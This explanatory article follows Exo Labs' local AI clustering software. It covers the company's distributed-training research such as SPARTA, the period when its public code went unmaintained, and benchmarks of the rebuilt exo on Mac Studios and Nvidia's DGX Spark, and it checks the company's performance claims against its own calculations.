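In its job advertisement, Exo Labs asked applicants to imagine a world "where no handful of companies controls access" to AI. Cheema wants this partly for privacy. He told VentureBeat that he wanted to ask a model whether he had any urgent messages without sending those messages to a company like OpenAI. By 2026 he was putting more emphasis on people's dependence on AI providers. The name "exo" comes from "exocortex", an external extension of the brain, and if AI becomes that important to people, a provider that closes an account takes away part of how they think. He described a friend in cybersecurity who lost access to Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT while testing a system's defences to make it safer.

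The strongest part of the company's case is that running a model on one's own computer solves that problem. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't read their messages or switch the model off, and a cluster can work without an internet connection.

Exo addresses how AI models are run, but not how they are trained. Cheema told VentureBeat that both were centralised, training highly so, because only a few companies could pay for clusters of processors costing tens of billions of dollars and run them for six months at a time. Exo's users depend on Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other developers to release weights, and those developers choose what goes into the models and when to publish them. If they stopped releasing weights, people could keep the models they had, but those would gradually fall behind. The weights also don't reveal what data a developer trained them on.

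Cheema accepted much of this in 2026, when he said that local AI needs both published weights and affordable hardware. One of his examples was GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with 754 billion parameters, which takes up about 1.5 TB at 16 bits. That would fill almost all the memory of three 512 GB Mac Studios, but Cheema said that buyers could no longer get that version. They would need at least six of the 256 GB version. People who want to avoid depending on a few AI companies may end up depending on Apple and its prices.

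He also still used Anthropic's Opus and other cloud models for his own work. He was optimistic about local models because, he argued, many everyday tasks need only so much intelligence. Once a model transcribes speech accurately or summarises an email well, a better one adds little, so a local model can be good enough even if the best models stay in data centres. This seems right for transcription but is less convincing for work such as programming, where Cheema said a new cloud model had recently surprised him by doing things he had thought out of reach.

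Local models that are good enough would reduce the largest companies' power over ordinary users, but someone would still have to train them. Exo Labs' more ambitious answer was to let people train models together on their own machines, and it was publishing research on this by December 2024.

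## Training research, a halt in public code and a rebuilt program in 2025

Training a model over home internet connections is hard because the machines have to keep exchanging the model itself. In the usual method, data parallelism, each machine holds a complete copy of the model and learns from different text. The copies drift apart with every training step, so the machines average them before starting the next one. At 16 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB, or 112 billion bits. Sending it once over a 100-megabit connection takes

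112 billion bits ÷ 100 million bits per second = 1,120 seconds,

which is nearly 20 minutes.

In a beginner's guide from December 2024, EXO Labs imagined training on 1,000 books that take a minute each. One machine would need 1,000 minutes. Two machines would need 505 minutes over a data-centre connection but 10,500 minutes, or about a week, over home internet, because each would stop for 20 minutes after every book.

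DiLoCo, a Google DeepMind method from 2023, lets each machine train alone for H steps before synchronising. An "inner" optimiser adjusts the weights on each machine, as in ordinary training. After H steps, an "outer" optimiser combines the changes from all the machines and updates the shared model. The company calculated that the two home machines would finish in 520 minutes with H = 500.

The timing is right, but the example understates how often the machines must synchronise. Each reads only 500 books, so with H = 500 they synchronise once, at the end. Exo Labs warned in a later post that copies trained separately and then merged often produce gibberish, so a real run needs many rounds. DiLoCo doesn't save memory either. Training with AdamW, the usual inner optimiser, commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so each machine would need around 112 GB for this model. Exo's main strength,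 pooling the memory of several computers, doesn't help when each one needs a full copy of the model.

### SPARTA

The last post in the December 2024 series, EXO Labs' *SPARTA*, presents a method developed under Matthew Reed and Baioumy. Instead of exchanging the whole model now and then, the machines exchange a small random part of it often. Each chosen parameter takes the average of its values on all the machines, and the rest stay as they are. If the machines share a fraction p of the parameters every H steps, the traffic falls by a factor of H/p compared with sharing everything at every step. For 0.5% every 20 steps, that is

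20 ÷ 0.005 = 4,000.

The 7-billion-parameter model would then need to send 70 MB every 20 steps, which takes about 6 seconds on the same home connection.

The real saving may be smaller, because if each machine picks its own parameters, it also has to send a list of which ones it picked. *AsyncMesh* (Ajanthan, Ramasinghe et al., 2026) counts this list as doubling the traffic, which would reduce the saving from a factor of 4,000 to 2,000. Machines could avoid sending the list by generating the same random choice from a shared starting number.

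If the machines share 0.5% of their parameters at every step, they average each parameter about once every 200 steps. In the company's tests, these small corrections still kept the copies of the model similar, and the correlation between their parameters reached 0.9 after about 1,000 steps.

EXO Labs tested SPARTA on NanoGPT, a language model with 124 million parameters, using two, four and eight machines. It averaged all the copies of the model and measured the averaged model's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. With two machines, SPARTA did about as well as full synchronisation. Sharing only every 20 steps reduced quality only slightly, but much longer gaps made training unstable.

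The company acknowledged that these results were early. The model tested was about 56 times smaller than the 7-billion-parameter model in the company's own example. The public SPARTA code also simulates several machines on one computer, so tests with it can show how well a model learns, but not how long training would take over a real network with slow or disconnected machines.

Beton, Reed and colleagues (2025), including both founders, presented the work in *Improving the Efficiency of Distributed Training Using Sparse Parameter Averaging* at a workshop of the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They combined SPARTA with DiLoCo, so that machines shared a tiny part of the model, such as 0.05%, at every step and the whole model at long intervals. They reported that this improved performance even with intervals 100 times longer. They also reported that it made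 training stable enough to use a higher learning rate, so the model learned faster.

The small exchanges limit how much total traffic falls. Sharing 0.05% of the model at every step amounts to sending the whole model once every 2,000 steps. If the interval between full synchronisations grew from 100 steps to 10,000, for example, traffic would fall about 17-fold rather than 100-fold.

Exo Labs also wanted other people to try such methods. Its *Accelerating distributed AI research with EXO Gym* explains that few researchers had experimented with distributed training because real networks of machines are troublesome to run. EXO Gym lets them simulate a network on a single computer with a few lines of code. In one example, an image-recognition network took 6,000 steps to reach a target on one simulated machine and fewer than 4,000 on two. But two machines process two batches of data per step,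 so together they did up to a third more work. The company called the result "far from conclusive".

Exo Labs planned to test the winning entries of an EXO Gym competition on eight Mac minis, using models of about 1 billion parameters. It also announced that it was scaling SPARTA to 48 Mac minis, with results "coming soon". It doesn't appear to have published any results from the 48-machine run, and the workshop paper's abstract doesn't mention such a run.

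Pluralis Research, a company that also works on decentralised training, ran the most useful outside test. Ajanthan and colleagues trained a model with 163 million parameters as two copies, each split across four processors. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, SPARTA reached a perplexity of 21.30, against 21.23 for full synchronisation. It came close on two other collections and did slightly better on a fourth. But the team shared 5% of the parameters at each step, ten times the share in Exo Labs' main tests and 100 times that in the workshop paper, so the result supports the idea but not the largest reductions in communication.

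Exo Labs had suggested that machines could keep training while they waited for the averages. When Ajanthan and colleagues let the averages arrive ten steps late, perplexity rose to 24.80. They fixed this by estimating how far the parameters had moved in the meantime, and their method then matched full synchronisation on a model with 1 billion parameters. They ran these experiments on data-centre processors with fast connections, so the results don't show whether home users could do the same.

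Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues continued work on the general idea in *SPICE* (2026), sending the parameters with the largest accumulated changes instead of random ones. They used 32 copies of a 134-million-parameter model, which is still tiny compared with the models people run on exo.

### DeepSeek R1 on two Mac Studios

In March 2025 Apple supplied Cheema with two Mac Studios, each with an M3 Ultra chip and 512 GB of memory. The technology writer John Gruber (2025) reported that within a day Cheema had connected them with a Thunderbolt 5 cable and was running the full DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. The two machines cost over $20,000.

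Gruber didn't give a speed, but the hardware would have limited a single request to about 22 tokens per second if the two Macs worked in turn, as exo's machines did at the time. At 8 bits per parameter, R1 reads about 37 GB of weights for each token, and an M3 Ultra reads 819 GB per second.

Gruber knew of no other way to run the full model for close to $20,000, but there were cheaper ways to run it with its weights rounded to 4 bits. In *I clustered four Framework Mainboards to test huge LLMs*, the hardware reviewer Jeff Geerling reported 16 tokens per second on one 512 GB Mac Studio, which cost just under $10,000. He had also got 4 tokens per second using only the main processor of a server that cost perhaps $12,000. The second Mac mainly let Cheema avoid the rounding.

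### The halt

Exo Labs updated its public code on 21 March, two days after Gruber's article, and then not again for at least six months. Ecosyste.ms recorded the date, and the directory AIbars still listed that date as the latest update in late September.

Geerling tried exo that August on four computers with a new AMD chip. He ran into problems that had gone unfixed for some time, concluded that exo "seems unmaintained" and gave up. He also tested it on Raspberry Pis, which Exo Labs had advertised as suitable. Geerling wrote in *I regret building this $3000 Pi AI cluster* that exo struggled with a 3-billion-parameter model on two or three of them.

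Users on Hacker News were angrier. One wrote that the founders had "ghosted the dev community and went closed-source". Two called the episode a "rug pull", slang for founders abandoning a project once it has attracted money or attention. Another asked why the community didn't continue the old code under a new name, which its licence allowed.

Exo Labs doesn't appear to have explained the halt publicly. In December, Geerling (2025) guessed in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* that the secrecy was "probably a side effect of working so closely with Apple". This is plausible for at least the later months. The rebuilt exo supported a new macOS feature as soon as Apple released it, so Exo Labs probably had early access, and Apple usually expects secrecy in return. But keeping Apple's feature secret wouldn't have prevented the company from fixing old bugs or telling users that a new version was coming.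 The accusation that exo had gone closed-source for good proved wrong, because the company published the new code.

Exo Labs probably moved the old code to the archived ex-exo repository between late September and the December release, though it hasn't said when. It put the rebuilt program in the original repository, which kept the tens of thousands of stars people had given the old one. In August 2026, the company's GitHub page listed 34 stars for ex-exo.

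### An Nvidia computer and a Mac

Exo Labs returned to public view in October 2025 with a test that combined a Mac Studio with Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI. A language model answers a request in two stages, and the test relied on the two stages suiting different hardware.

The model first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill. It can work on all the prompt's tokens together, so calculation speed is the limit. It then writes its answer one token at a time, a stage called decode. It has to read its weights from memory for each new token, so memory speed matters more. By the company's figures, the Spark calculates about four times as fast as the Mac Studio, while the Mac reads memory three times as fast. The obvious plan is to run prefill on the Spark and decode on the Mac.

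The Spark then has to send the Mac the KV cache, the data it computed and stored while processing the prompt. Exo sent the cache one layer at a time while the Spark worked on the next layer. For the company's test, the cache takes up roughly 0.5 GB at 8 bits, which a 10-gigabit cable carries in less than half a second. The Spark needed 1.47 seconds to process the prompt, so it could send nearly all of the cache during that time.

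EXO Labs' *NVIDIA DGX Spark™ + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference* gives these times for Llama 3.1 8B, with a prompt of 8,192 tokens and an answer of 32:

| Set-up | Prompt | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Studio alone | 5.57 s | 0.85 s | 6.42 s |
| DGX Spark alone | 1.47 s | 2.87 s | 4.34 s |
| Both together | 1.47 s | 0.85 s | 2.32 s |

Together, the Mac and the Spark were 2.8 times as fast as the Mac alone and 1.9 times as fast as the Spark alone. The "4x" in the title fits only the prompt stage, where the gain was 3.8-fold. The company also said the Spark alone was 1.9 times as fast as the Mac, but its own times give a ratio of 1.5.

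The very short answer makes the combination look better than it usually would. The Mac takes about 27 milliseconds per token, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 32 seconds on the Mac alone and 28 with the Spark's help, a gain of only 15%. The method helps most when the prompt is a long document and the reply is brief.

The number of Sparks used is also unclear. Exo Labs had received two, and Tom's Hardware reported that it used both, but the company's results mention only "DGX Spark". The company's announcement of 15 October, which Alpha Insights reproduced, listed a Spark at $3,999 and the Mac at $5,599, for a total of $9,598 with one Spark or $13,597 with two.

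EXO Labs wrote that EXO 1.0 handled all this automatically. Yet in December Geerling said the developers had "teased" the combination. King of Computer Media's *Would connecting DGX Spark and Mac Studio together be faster* (2026) reports a later test, which it attributes to Geerling, that took days of programming to set up. The machines couldn't find each other on the network, although automatic discovery had been one of exo's selling points from the start.

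In that test, with an 8-billion-parameter model, the pair processed a prompt of about 4,000 tokens only 12% faster than the Mac alone and generated the answer about 20% more slowly. At those speeds, the Mac alone would finish first on answers longer than about 120 tokens. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the pair processed the prompt more than twice as fast as the Mac. The tester advised buying one powerful Nvidia workstation card instead.

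By 2026, Cheema thought that prefill mattered less than people assumed. In his AI Engineer talk, he said that AI agents send nearly the same instructions with every request, so a computer can process them once, then store and reuse the result.

### The rebuilt exo

Exo 1.0 came out on 18 December 2025. The old program had mostly used pipeline parallelism, so extra machines didn't speed up a single request. The new one added tensor parallelism, which lets all the machines work on each layer at once.

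The machines then have to combine their partial results, typically twice per layer, so a model with about 60 layers needs about 120 exchanges for each token. Geerling put the delay between two Macs at about 300 microseconds over an ordinary connection, which adds up to 36 milliseconds per token. Even if the calculation took no time, the cluster couldn't exceed 28 tokens per second.

Apple removed much of this delay in macOS 26.2 with RDMA (remote direct memory access) over Thunderbolt, which lets one Mac read another's memory without going through the usual networking software. The delay fell below 50 microseconds, or about 6 milliseconds per token in the example.

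In its new README, EXO Labs put the gain from tensor parallelism at 1.8 times on two devices and 3.2 times on four. Geerling tested exo on four Mac Studios that Apple had lent him, worth just under $40,000 together. AppleInsider gives his speeds for DeepSeek V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters:

| Macs | Tokens per second | Gain in Geerling's test | Company's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.1 | – | – |
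| 2 | 27.8 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4 | 32.5 | 1.5 times | 3.2 times |

The rebuilt program sped up single requests, which the old one couldn't, but by much less than the company's figures. These speeds fit a pattern in which about 25 of the 47 milliseconds that one Mac spends on each token stay the same however many Macs share the work. If that held for larger clusters, even a very large one would reach only about 40 tokens per second. DeepSeek V3.1 uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, so there is little calculation to divide among the Macs. A model that uses all its parameters would probably gain more.

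A cluster is easier to justify for models that don't fit on one Mac. Kimi K2 Thinking has a trillion parameters and takes up more than 600 GB. It ran at 21.6 tokens per second on two Macs and 28.3 on four.

Weinbach (2025), in *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*, tested the same model on an identical set of Macs, also on loan from Apple. He reported about 25 tokens per second with RDMA and 5 without it. The gap shows how much tensor parallelism depends on a fast connection, but it overstates exo's advantage over other software. In Geerling's test, llama.cpp, a rival open-source program without RDMA, reached 18.5 tokens per second on two Macs, and exo was only 17% faster.

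Weinbach wrote that buying the cluster just to run such a model for himself made no sense, because a cloud service is cheaper. He saw more promise in offices that already own several powerful Macs and could use them together.

Geerling thought the cluster was excellent when it worked, but he was using pre-release software and often had to restart all the machines. Thunderbolt has no equivalent of a network switch, so he had to connect every Mac directly to every other one. He had seen RDMA clusters of up to four Macs. He still had "underlying trust issues" with exo because its developers had disappeared for so long.

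### Fewer devices, and local.ai

EXO Labs had advertised exo in its old README for phones, Raspberry Pis and "pretty much any device". In December 2025, Geerling noticed that Raspberry Pi support was gone. The company's website now lists Macs with Apple's own chips as supported hardware, plus Linux for people who install exo from source. RDMA also requires Thunderbolt 5, which the $599 Mac minis in Cheema's 2024 cluster don't have.

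Cheema said the company gave up on phones because of battery life and heat. An iPhone battery holds about 10 to 15 watt-hours, and running a model can use 10 to 15 watts, so the battery lasts around an hour. In the company's tests, the phone also became too hot to hold. The 2024 launch video therefore advertised a setup that few people could have used for long. The company's website still mentions AI "on your phone" as part of its vision.

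With fewer kinds of device to support, Exo Labs turned to helping people choose among them. In December 2024 it had started a benchmark site that reported how fast models ran on particular machines. The site's successor, local.ai, was online by 13 August 2026, when a forum user posted screenshots of it in *Get it before its gone.... Local.AI*. According to the company profile published with *State of the Union*, a conference session by Khalil, Cheema and colleagues (2026), local.ai compares whole set-ups by how well they complete a task, how long they take and what they cost.

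This is a better guide for buyers than tokens per second, since a fast model that gets the task wrong is of little use. A set-up includes the model, the computer, the program that runs the model and the "harness", the software that gives an AI agent its tools and instructions. Cheema said the same model can perform completely differently in two harnesses. But Exo Labs produces the speed and evaluation data itself, and it has an interest in the results because exo is one of the programs that people might choose.
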